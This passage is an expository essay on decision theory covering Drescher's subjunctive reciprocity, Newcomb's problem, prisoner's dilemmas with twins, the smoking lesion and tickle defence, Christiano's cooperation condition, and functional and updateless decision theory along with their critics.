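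In the book, Drescher calls this kind of reason to help "subjunctive reciprocity" and "acausal self-interest". He contrasts asking "What's in it for me?" with asking how I would like it if others treated me that way, which he connects with the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative. In the talk, he said the idea would explain why people sometimes help others when doing so is against their own interests on balance. He hoped it might also indicate what values to want or expect in an artificial intelligence. Clark describes the result as an ethics of enlightened self-interest that needs nothing beyond the physical world and the agents in it.

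The ethics applies only where the symmetry holds, though. Ann has a reason to help Ben because somebody in a position like hers is deciding whether to help her. If she can be sure she will never need a certain kind of help, the argument gives her no reason to provide it. How far the symmetry extends also depends on how she describes her decision. Many people face the same decision if she describes it as whether to give up a little so that a stranger gains a lot, but very few do if she describes it as whether to give a dollar to Ben. The players in Drescher's dilemma have identical payoffs, so the question of description does not come up. It would come up constantly in ordinary life, where Ann could always find some difference between her situation and Carla's.

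### Means and mere correlations

Drescher said that the theory sketched in his book could be seen as a "modified evidentialist theory". Like evidential decision theory, it holds that an agent may act on a link that is not causal. It has to differ from evidential decision theory because an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes when they are transparent, and because some evidence is plainly no reason to act.

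According to Clark, the book approaches the subject through the example of crossing a street safely. A careful pedestrian crosses only when no cars are coming, so her crossing is excellent evidence that the road is clear. But she would be foolish to cross *so that* the road will be clear. The correlation exists only because she looks first and decides whether to cross based on what she sees. If she began crossing so that the road would be clear, the correlation would soon break down.

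The raised hand is different because the old state will have had P whether Drescher raises his hand on a whim or in order for that state to have had P. One can therefore count a link as a means to an end only if it still holds when someone acts for the sake of that end. The link between the agent's choice and the predictor's simulation meets this condition, but the link between crossing and a clear road does not.

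An agent can also remove misleading evidence by examining her own desires. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. An agent who notices the desire already has her evidence about the gene, so whether she smokes gives her no further evidence. Drescher doubted that this would always work. If everyone wants to smoke and the gene only makes the desire stronger, she may not be able to tell whether the gene has strengthened hers, and her choice could still be evidence about the gene.

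In a 2009 post also titled *Good and Real*, a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts Drescher's conclusions but finds the subjunctive relation puzzling. It behaves much like a causal relation, and the reviewer cannot see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is causal. The reviewer prefers to say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "cause". On this view, people make their choices at a different time from when they notice that those choices are irrevocable.

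The causal reading is not so strange if the agent makes her choice before the predictor takes its snapshot. But the predictor could take its snapshot before she is born, and in the example of the raised hand, the relevant state existed a billion years ago, before anyone had chosen anything. In such cases, the reviewer would have to say that causes can work backwards in time. Drescher keeps the word "cause" for how earlier states of the universe produce later ones, which fits ordinary usage better.

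The relation also differs from causation in that it depends on how the act comes about. If a bystander pushed Row's hand onto the wrong button, her twin would not press the wrong button too, because the match depends on their deliberating alike. By contrast, a brick breaks a window whether someone throws it or knocks it off a ledge.

The other half of the reviewer's dilemma is harder to answer. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) also argued for a relation that is stronger than evidence but is not causation. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical universe in which he has a double. If Leslie threw stones, his double would too. Leslie says he can therefore *ensure* that stones fly on the other side, which is more than having evidence that they will. A causal decision theorist can agree that the double would throw stones and still ask why this should matter to Leslie's decision.

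Drescher was dissatisfied with answers of this kind. He criticised Leslie's proposal that people should choose as though they were also choosing for others with a similar causal structure. When Yudkowsky presented a theory in which an agent sets the output of a shared computation, Drescher called it more promising than any other he knew, including his own, but worried that it might simply assume the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem. In his view, a theory has to justify the step from "I take both boxes" to "the simulation probably does too". One could instead say that the simulation does match the agent, but might not if she took both boxes.

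Drescher's own account has the same gap. He said that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the subjunctive relation, which he did not have. Instead, he offered the answers that such a theory should give in a few test cases. Those cases give some reason to think that there is a relation intermediate between causation and mere correlation, but the talk contains no separate argument for it that would persuade someone who rejects his answers.

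### Leaving the visible thousand dollars

The transparent boxes are the hardest of these cases to accept, because the agent can see $1,001,000 and Drescher advises her to leave $1,000 of it behind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one. He considers taking one box irrational even though almost everyone who does so ends up with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with $1,000.

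The objection can be made without dominance reasoning. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the causal dominance principle is false, but they still defend taking both boxes by linking rational choice to guidance and to what would actually have the most value. When the boxes are transparent, the agent can see which act would have the most value.

Drescher replies that people who accept his advice do better, because a person who rejects it never sees the million. If the predictor is perfect, nobody leaves with $1,001,000. If it sometimes errs, a few people who intend to take both boxes will see the million and leave with more than any one-boxer. Drescher is comparing kinds of people before anyone knows what the box contains, while Schwarz is comparing the acts open to someone who already sees the money, who would get $1,000 less by following Drescher's advice than by taking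 both boxes.

A compromise view is that the chooser should become the kind of person who takes one box, even though doing so is irrational when the time comes. Schwarz found a similar view among his undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers in his class were evidential decision theorists. Many argued from the idea of committing to one box, and agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

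Drescher does not accept the compromise. Unless a disposition prevents the agent from choosing later, she still needs a reason to act on it when the time comes, and he sees no good explanation of why having cultivated it earlier would give her one. If the snapshot were taken before her birth, she could not have cultivated a disposition beforehand, yet a person who takes one box could still expect to do better.

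Her reason therefore has to be the subjunctive relation itself. When the boxes are opaque, she can suppose that the large box would be empty if she took both without contradicting anything she knows, but when they are transparent, this supposition contradicts what she sees. The agent near the cliff also supposes something false when it imagines going left, but it holds the cliff's location fixed. Drescher wrote that anyone who reasons about what would happen must specify what to hold fixed, and that different specifications give different kinds of "if". His examples do not provide a general rule for when an agent may suppose that something she sees is different, as with the money, and when she must hold it fixed, as with the cliff.

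## One's own choice as evidence of another's

An evidential decision theorist can recommend cooperation without explaining Drescher's subjunctive relation. She only has to consider how much more likely Column is to cooperate if Row cooperates than if Row defects. If Row's cooperation would be strong enough evidence that Column will cooperate, Row should cooperate.

### How much evidence is enough

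Let p be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row cooperates, and q the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

V(cooperate) = 3p

V(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Row should therefore cooperate if 3p is greater than 1 + 4q. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.3. Cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.2, so she cooperates. If q rises to 0.4 and p stays the same, defecting is worth 2.6, so she defects.

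The more likely Column is to cooperate if Row defects, the harder it is for Row to justify cooperating. If q is above 1/2, she should defect even if she is certain that he would match her cooperation. If she thinks he is equally likely to match her choice whether she cooperates or defects, with probability r, then p = r and q = 1 − r, and the condition becomes r > 5/7, the threshold from the twin case. When r is 75%, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2. When r is 70%, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting is worth 2.2.

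In some games only the gap between p and q matters. Suppose that cooperating always costs a player c and always gives the other player b. Row then expects pb − c from cooperating and qb from defecting, apart from whatever she gets in any case, so she should cooperate if

p − q > c/b

In the online essay's example, each prisoner serves one year if neither informs and two if both do, while a lone informer goes free and his accomplice serves three. *A Case for Cooperation* thus uses a game in which staying silent always adds one year to a prisoner's own sentence and takes two off the other's. Silence gives him a shorter expected sentence only if the other prisoner's probability of staying silent is more than 50 percentage points higher when he stays silent than when he informs. In Drescher's version, a player gives up $1 so that the other gets $99, and a gap of just over one percentage point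 is enough. With the usual payoffs, the sacrifice depends on the other player's choice, because defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

Row also needs a basis for her estimates of p and q. The essay represents the players' shared background as a common cause, with one arrow to Alice's choice and another to Bob's. If Alice and Bob are siblings, they may have similar values and experiences, so each one's choice is evidence of the other's.

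For example, suppose half of all families are trusting, and their children cooperate 90% of the time. The other families are wary, and their children cooperate 10% of the time. Row and Column are siblings, and Row doesn't know which kind of family they come from. If she cooperates, the probability that the family is trusting rises from 50% to 90%, so p is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. By the same reasoning, q is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so Row should cooperate.

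An economist friend of the essay's author called this kind of thinking motivated reasoning. On his view, a player who wants her opponent to cooperate talks herself into believing that he will do as she does. This is a fair complaint against someone who adjusts her probabilities to suit the choice she would like to make. Row's come from facts about families that she could have looked up before playing. (The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria add the requirement that both players' choices be best by such conditional probabilities at once.)

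### Lewis's single problem

If evidence of this kind is a reason to cooperate, it should also be a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Steven Brams described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of that problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975). Lewis went further and argued that the two are the same problem.

Lewis changed the prisoners' payoffs to make their dilemma easier to compare with Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. If she leaves it, her partner gets $1,000,000. So she gets her own million only if her partner leaves his thousand, and she cannot affect whether he does. An agent in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, except that she gets the million only if someone predicted she would leave the thousand. Lewis removed this difference in four steps.

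1. The prediction need not come before the choice. It could come at the same time or afterwards, provided that the agent cannot affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one.
3. The best process of this kind is simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her problem. The replica could be a living duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus, and it need not be exact.
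4. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

Lewis then asked how reliable a replica has to be before the two conceptions of rationality conflict. He averaged the probability that it matches the agent if she takes the thousand, which is 1 − q, and the probability that it matches her if she leaves it, which is p. The average is (1 + p − q)/2. Leaving the thousand costs her $1,000 and gives her partner $1,000,000, so an evidential decision theorist leaves it once p − q exceeds 0.001. The average is then above 0.5005, so the partner only has to be a slightly better guide than a coin toss. Below that figure, taking the thousand is rational on both conceptions.

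Lewis would take the thousand in any case. He granted that people who leave it justifiably believe that they will probably get the million. But he denied that this is a reason to leave the thousand, since taking it would have made them a thousand better off whether or not they got the million. Leslie, who held that a player can ensure what an exact double does, complained that Lewis's own points should have persuaded him otherwise.

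Lewis held that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, and he used this to answer critics who refused to draw lessons from a case as outlandish as Newcomb's. He observed that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Philosophers have not settled on his answer, which was to take both boxes. In a 2009 survey cited in *Can you control the past?*, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

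### Matching without evidence

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Badici (2023) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* that Sobel was considering players who are nearly certain to choose alike. This can mean two things. One player, Row, may be nearly certain that the other, Column, will cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects, as she would be with a twin. Or Row may be nearly certain only that their choices will in fact match.

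The difference matters when Row can already guess what both of them will do. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that Column will too. The probability that their choices match is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. Yet if she cooperates, Column is still 99% likely to defect, because her choice is no evidence about his. Both p and q are 0.01, so cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting is worth 1.04. An evidential decision theorist will therefore defect, as will a causal one.

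Badici accepts Sobel's example but thinks it does not refute Lewis's thesis. On Lewis's account, Column is a replica of Row because they reason alike, and two players can be nearly certain to choose alike without reasoning alike. Lewis also wrote in a footnote that even when the partners are too unlike each other for the theories to disagree, this "non-problem" could legitimately count as a version of Newcomb's problem. So the dispute is partly about how widely to use the name. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991), Sobel repeated that some but not all dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and argued that some but not all Newcomb problems are dilemmas.

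Sobel's example is still a useful warning against estimating p and q from how often people match. In a population where 99% of people defect, almost any two of them will make the same choice, but that doesn't give either a reason to cooperate.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected more strongly that a dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But then they can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici replied that Lewis never required so much confidence. With an average reliability of 0.5005, the players should think they are almost as likely to choose differently as to choose alike.

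### The smoking lesion

Lewis thought people who cooperate with a twin confuse good news with good results. Causal decision theorists often make the point with the smoking lesion, a medical example in which following the evidence seems plainly foolish. In it, a lesion kills most people who have it and also makes them likely to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Almost everyone who smokes has the lesion, and almost nobody else does.

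Suppose smoking is worth 1 and having the lesion is worth −100. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have it, the evidential formula gives

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89

V(abstain) = −0.1 × 100 = −10

It seems that an evidential decision theorist should abstain from smoking. But she either already has the lesion or never will, and smoking would make her better off by 1 in either case. Abstaining would only be what Lewis called managing the news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast when it describes a player's cooperation with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious".

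The smoking lesion case and the prisoner's dilemma against a twin have the same structure. Smoking and defecting are each better whatever the unknown facts are, but each is evidence that those facts are unfavorable. An evidential decision theorist who thinks it absurd to give up smoking in the lesion case has to explain why a similar calculation is acceptable when the other player is a twin. If she can't, the lesion case is a reason to distrust the whole method.

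### Learning from one's motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that evidential decision theory does not have these foolish consequences. If the lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to, a woman who notices the desire already has evidence that she has the lesion, like the agent with Drescher's smoking gene. Smoking would give her no further evidence of it, so she may as well smoke. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the urge she notices.

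*Can you control the past?* gives an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You wake up with all your clocks broken and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late already, and many of them run because they know they are late. You don't know the time, and once you have taken into account your reasons for running, including any hunches about the hour, the act of running is no further evidence that you are late.

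More formally, suppose that a cause C produces both a sign S and an effect E. Knowing C *screens off* the sign if

P(E | C and S) = P(E | C)

Anyone who already knows that C holds can ignore S when estimating how likely E is. For the smoker, the relevant fact is her own desire. In Newcomb's problem, Eells took the agent's beliefs and desires to be the common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows them, the million is equally likely to be there whichever choice she makes, so she should take both boxes. Eells defended evidential decision theory by arguing that it gives the same answers as causal decision theory without using the notion of causation.

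The same reasoning undermines cooperation between the siblings. Suppose Row thinks about her childhood and works out which kind of family they come from.

| What Row knows about the family | p | q | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| It was trusting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| It was wary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

She has a case for cooperating only while she doesn't know which kind of family it is. Once she knows, her own choice is no further evidence of Column's, and she should defect. She can foresee this before she starts to think, since she would want to defect whichever kind of family it turned out to be.

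In his original argument, Eells assumed that the effects of a common cause are always independent of each other once one knows the cause, a pattern called a conjunctive fork. Eells and Sober later defended the evidential theory without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*. The more persistent objections concern self-knowledge. Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that decision theory should guide them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know her motives but not how they produce her choice, in which case the choice can still give her new information.

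For such cases, Eells had already developed a version in which the agent keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Sobel thought it still failed in some cases, and that even where it succeeded, the evidential theorist would be giving the right advice for the wrong reason.

In Demski's example of the kind of ignorance that causes trouble, the lesion makes people value smoking, but they cannot observe what they value even as they act on it. An evidential decision theorist in their position abstains. *Can you control the past?* reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano doesn't count this against evidential decision theory, because someone who lacks a critical fact can decide badly no matter how good their decision procedure is.

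### What is left to learn from a twin

Row knows what she wants and what she believes about the game, and she knows that Twin wants and believes the same things about his own position. Even if Eells is right about the smoker, it follows that Row has no reason to cooperate with Twin only if her choice would give her no further evidence about his.

When the players are exact copies running one deterministic program, Row can learn a great deal about Twin's choice from her own, even if she already knows her motives. Suppose she has listed every motive she has and still can't tell what she will decide. Twin has the same motives and will reach a decision from them in the same way, so if she ends up cooperating, she learns that he cooperates too. Given everything she knew about her motives, the probability that he cooperates is still 1 if she cooperates (p) and 0 if she defects (q). The smoker's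 case differs because, by assumption, nothing that happens between her desire and her lighting a cigarette has any further connection with the lesion.

Row could lose this evidence by learning more about her reasoning. Suppose she becomes convinced that her motives lead to defecting, and that she has only a 5% chance of cooperating, through a slip of the hand. Twin has the same chance of slipping, independently of hers. Then p and q are both 0.05, and she should defect. She is now in the situation Sobel described, where the players will almost certainly match but neither choice is evidence about the other. If the program they share also produced the slips, Row's cooperating would again be conclusive evidence that Twin cooperates.

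So the tickle defence leaves Row a reason to cooperate to the extent that she and Twin share whatever she still doesn't know about her choice. Simon Huttegger, who has refined Eells's approach, noted a similar limit in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential and causal theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. An exact copy is an equally good guide to her choice without such knowledge, because he goes through the same reasoning, including the parts she cannot observe.

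An agent who already knew exactly what she would do could not use the evidential formula. Calculating how likely Twin is to cooperate given that Row does requires dividing by the probability that Row cooperates, which is zero if Row is certain she will defect. Isaac Levi thought that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for her own acts, and rejected evidential decision theory for relying on them. James Joyce replied that she may have them. He argued that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about what she will do entirely on earlier evidence, because her decision is itself new evidence. Row could then know a good deal about her motives and still treat her choice as open.

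Copies that are only roughly alike are an intermediate case. *Can you control the past?* considers small errors in the copying, or a blue hat for one player and a red hat for the other. Such differences would probably leave most of the correlation between the players' choices intact. A more serious difference is a light that tells one player her copy has already chosen. Some people who see the light will decide that they might as well defect, which may not have occurred to their copies, who saw no light. Row needs to know how often such a copy makes the same choice as she does when the real payoffs are at stake, and agreement on other questions may be a poor guide to that.

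### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

People who are not copies of each other can have several reasons to cooperate, none of which is enough alone. Christiano separates three of them in a game between two civilisations that see each other through a wormhole for one day and will never meet again. Each civilisation picks one person to play. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other player a 2% chance of dying. A player's own risk of dying is therefore 1% if both cooperate, 2% if both defect, about 3% if only that player cooperates, and zero if only the other player does.

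| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1% | 3% |
| Row defects | 0% | 2% |

*Kindness*, K, is how much Row cares about Column's survival compared with her own. Cooperating raises her risk by one percentage point and lowers his by two, so kindness is reason enough to cooperate if K is more than a half. In that case the game is not a true prisoner's dilemma by her own values, since she prefers to cooperate whatever he does.

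*Correlation* is the direct link between the players' decisions. Christiano measures it by C, the gap between p and q that comes from similarities in how the players decide. Cooperating raises a player's own risk by one point and lowers the other player's by two, so a purely selfish player gains from cooperating only if this gap exceeds a half, as derived earlier.

*Reciprocity* depends on Column's beliefs about Row. He may make decisions in quite a different way from her but cooperate only with people he expects to cooperate. If he is good at predicting her, her cooperation is evidence that he predicted it and cooperated in response. R is the part of the gap that comes through his prediction. If he always follows this policy and predicts her correctly 60% of the time, whichever way she chooses, R is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If there is only an even chance that he follows the policy, and he otherwise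 ignores his prediction, R falls to 0.1.

Measured in percentage points, cooperating costs Row 1. She gains 2K from sparing Column, and because he is more likely to cooperate by C + R, her own expected risk falls by 2(C + R). She should therefore cooperate if 2K + 2(C + R) is greater than 1, which gives Christiano's condition:

K + C + R > 1/2

If K is 0.2 and C and R are 0.1 each, the total is 0.4 and Row defects. If K is 0.3, C is 0.1 and R is 0.2, the total is 0.6 and she cooperates, although none of the three would have been enough alone.

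The condition slightly overstates the case for cooperating, because it leaves out the 1% risk that Column accepts if he cooperates. Row cares about that risk too if she is kind. Including it subtracts K(C + R)/2 from the left-hand side, which lowers the total in the second example from 0.6 to 0.555. The correction is zero if Row is entirely selfish or if her choice is no evidence about Column's.

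The threshold of a half comes from the ratio of the two risks. If defecting put the other player at 20% risk instead of 2%, and cooperating still put the player herself at 1% risk, a total of just over 0.05 would be enough. Christiano is fairly confident that a player should cooperate once the ratio is large enough, unless she wants the other player dead. For him the open question is how large the ratio has to be, which depends on figures nobody knows well.

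Christiano finds C especially hard to estimate. Two strangers who spend a day deciding how nice to be to an alien probably have something in common, so he doubts that the correlation is exactly zero, but he thinks it could be extremely small. Much of it may also vanish once a player has seen how other people behave in prisoner's dilemmas, just as the siblings' correlation vanished when Row worked out how their family had raised them. R is unlikely to compensate for a small C, because people have no technology for predicting one another accurately, and he doesn't expect reciprocity alone to motivate players like us much.

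One reader questioned whether C and R can be separated. People's habits of dealing with others already include rough predictions about how others behave, and evolution may have made people kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from each of its two sources, but Row doesn't need to know that to use the condition, which depends only on their sum.

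In a single game between strangers, C + R may be close to zero, in which case Row should defect unless she cares about Column nearly half as much as she cares about herself. Christiano thinks the stronger reasons to cooperate come from combining these motives, above all when a player's choice correlates slightly with the choices of a very large population. He calls his analysis very rough and says some of the correlations it depends on seem almost impossible to assess.

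## Choosing the output of a shared procedure

An evidential decision theorist considers everything her choice is evidence for. Starting in 2009, several writers on the forum LessWrong developed a narrower rule. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a computation. For each possible output, she asks what would happen if the computation produced it everywhere it runs. If her twin runs the same computation, she is in effect choosing for both of them.

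The rule has three main versions. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described what was later called *updateless decision theory*. Yudkowsky set out his *timeless decision theory* in 2010. According to Demski, Yudkowsky shared Hofstadter's core intuition but tried to reclaim the word "rational" for it. Most critics discuss the third version, *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Levinstein and Soares later gave a peer-reviewed statement of it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

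### The rule and the twin

Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that has received an input, X, and must return an output. If S returns Y, every program that calls S with input X receives Y. A differently written program that always gives the same answers as S will also return Y. The physical universe counts as one more program that runs S. An agent in this position should choose the output whose results across all these programs she likes best.

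*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the example of two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048, much like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. The displays agree because both depend on the same sum. If both calculators are pink, their colours match only by coincidence. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink. A functional decision theorist acts on links like the one between the displays but not on coincidences like the matching colours. The link between the displays is Drescher's subjunctive relation, with a computation connecting the two sides.

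The rule as a formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, V is how good the result is for her, and E is the expected value. G is a graph with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. The "do" operation, from Pearl's work on causation, sets one node of the graph to a chosen value and updates only the nodes downstream. The rule's name appears on both sides because the agent's model of the world includes a node for the output of her own procedure, which she can include without knowing the output in advance.

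A causal decision theorist can use the same method but intervene on a different node. She maximises E(V | do(Act = a), x), where Act is her own physical act.

For Row and her twin, the relevant part of the graph is

Row's act ← output of the procedure → Twin's act

1. Row sets the output to "cooperate". Both acts lie downstream, so both players cooperate and she gets 3.
2. She sets the output to "defect". Both players defect and she gets 1.
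3. She prefers 3, so her procedure outputs "cooperate".

If Row instead set her own act, as a causal decision theorist does, Twin's act would not change, because no arrow runs from one act to the other. Row would defect for the same reason as before.

An evidential decision theorist usually agrees with a functional one about the twin. They part ways when each player has an independent 5% chance of slipping into the opposite act and Row is already convinced that her procedure outputs "defect". The evidential theorist then defects, but a functional one still compares the two outputs. If the output is "cooperate", Row's expected payoff is

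0.95² × 3 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 5 + 0.05² × 1 ≈ 2.95

A similar calculation for "defect" gives about 1.15. She therefore cooperates, whatever she previously expected to do.

### Correlations the rule ignores

The theories are also meant to disagree about the smoking lesion. In that problem, no arrow runs from the output of the agent's procedure to the lesion. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore does not change the probability of cancer, so she smokes.

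Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the lesion should be treated differently from Newcomb's predictor. Before the prediction is made, a causal decision theorist would accept an offer to bind herself to taking one box, because doing so makes the million more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that does nothing for her health. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision, even though she gives the same kind of answer to both once she is in them.

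Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lesion is a poor test, because it works only if the agent does not know her own desires, and an evidential decision theorist can use the tickle defence. They prefer a case of blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay.

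An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them. So she pays, and she would do so even if she knew her own motives perfectly. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is t, someone who would pay loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and someone who would refuse loses 1,000,000t. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

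### Choosing a policy before knowing one's position

The node in the formula depends on the input x. Players who run the same program but have seen different things therefore set different nodes, and the argument for cooperating with a twin can fail.

Suppose a fair coin puts one of two such players in seat A and the other in seat B, and each sees her seat before choosing. A player in seat A who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 6. A player in seat B who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. Row is in seat A. If she sets only the output for seat A, Twin's act doesn't change, because it depends on the output for seat B. Row would then lose 1 point by cooperating and gain nothing, so she defects. Twin reasons in the same way, and they both get 0.

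Now suppose Row chooses a *policy*, a rule giving an act for each seat, as if she had not yet seen which seat she is in. Twin faces the same choice of policy, so their situations are symmetric again. Both players will follow whatever policy the program selects.

| Act in seat A | Act in seat B | Player in A gets | Player in B gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
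| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row is equally likely to end up in either seat, so she chooses the policy with the highest average payoff and cooperates. The post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests this treatment of unequal games and compares it to the approach of the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

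Wei Dai's original theory did not quite do this. It ignored what the agent had observed when assigning probabilities, but it still chose an output for one input at a time. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, reports that he later found cases where such agents fail to coordinate. In his example, two identical agents receive different inputs and do well only if they give different outputs. Neither can work out her half of the solution without settling the other half. The repaired version, as McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it, scores each complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

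EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is how good that history is, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent thinks it is if she implements the mapping f. She finds the best mapping before she looks at her input, then returns the output that mapping assigns to the input.

Choosing by policy can hurt a player who already knows her position. If cooperating in seat A gave the other player only 1.5 points, mutual cooperation would still have the highest average, 1.25. But the player in seat B would end up with −0.5, less than if both had defected. She would be accepting this loss because of what she would have gained in seat A.

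Counterfactual mugging has the same feature with only one person deciding. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In Wei Dai's version, an agent with $100 faces a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who pays ends up with $5,050 on average, and one who refuses ends up with $100. Once she sees heads, paying leaves her with nothing, but an updateless agent still pays.

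### The visible bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a much harsher example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. She will never meet another predictor. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box, because if her procedure gave that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. MacAskill thinks that when an agent knows exactly what each act will bring her, any decision theory should tell her to take the best one, and that functional decision theory fails this minimal test.

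In reply, Demski judges the policy by the odds given in the problem. Before anyone looks in the boxes, an agent who would take the left-hand one saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He compares the agent in that one case to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. But the gambler's money is already gone, whereas the agent can still take the other box.

Wei Dai conceded more. If the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb, she cannot be sure she isn't the simulation. A selfish person would reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, but that taking the bomb kills her if she is real, so she should pay the $100. An updateless agent cannot be selfish in this way, because her preferences are about how the whole world goes and do not specify which person in it is her. Wei Dai considered this a real problem for applying the theory to humans.

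His point also applies to the two seats. Row has a reason to maximise the average payoff only if, after seeing her seat, she still cares how she would have fared in the other one. If she cares only about the person now in seat A, she can agree that the policy was the best one to adopt and still defect.

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate over such cases as an impasse between fixed intuitions. It proposes treating the policy as cooperation with one's past self, like keeping a promise, rather than as a consequence of decision theory. This fits the bomb case better than the case of two strangers, who may share a procedure without ever having been able to promise each other anything.

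### Whether the theory's followers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares think the strongest argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it end up better off, as twins do when both cooperate. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the theory's followers would do badly under a government that tortured them for believing it. A reader replied that one can invent such a government for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had already limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which an agent's results depend on what she does or would do and not on how she decides.

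Schwarz doubts that anyone can define fairness without favouring one theory. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the result depends on a box whose contents she cannot affect. Demski thinks the claim can be made precise for games with a single player, where the best policy is the one with the highest expected value at the start. He acknowledges that this does not cover games with several players, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

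### Supposing that a computation had another output

Row's procedure is mathematical, so if it outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it could not have output "defect", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. One of the two outputs she compares is therefore impossible, yet she has to say what would happen if it occurred. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with the causal one, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula takes the graph as given, and they have no general method for constructing it.

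Schwarz worries in *On Functional Decision Theory* about supposing that the theory gives an output it doesn't give. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, the opaque one would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also asks whether Row, when she supposes a different output for this problem, may keep the theory's outputs for every other problem fixed.

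Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent only needs to handle narrow questions about how others would respond to her procedure. The analogy with mathematicians helps only while the answer is unknown, but their agent is supposed to keep comparing both outputs even when she is almost certain which one she will give.

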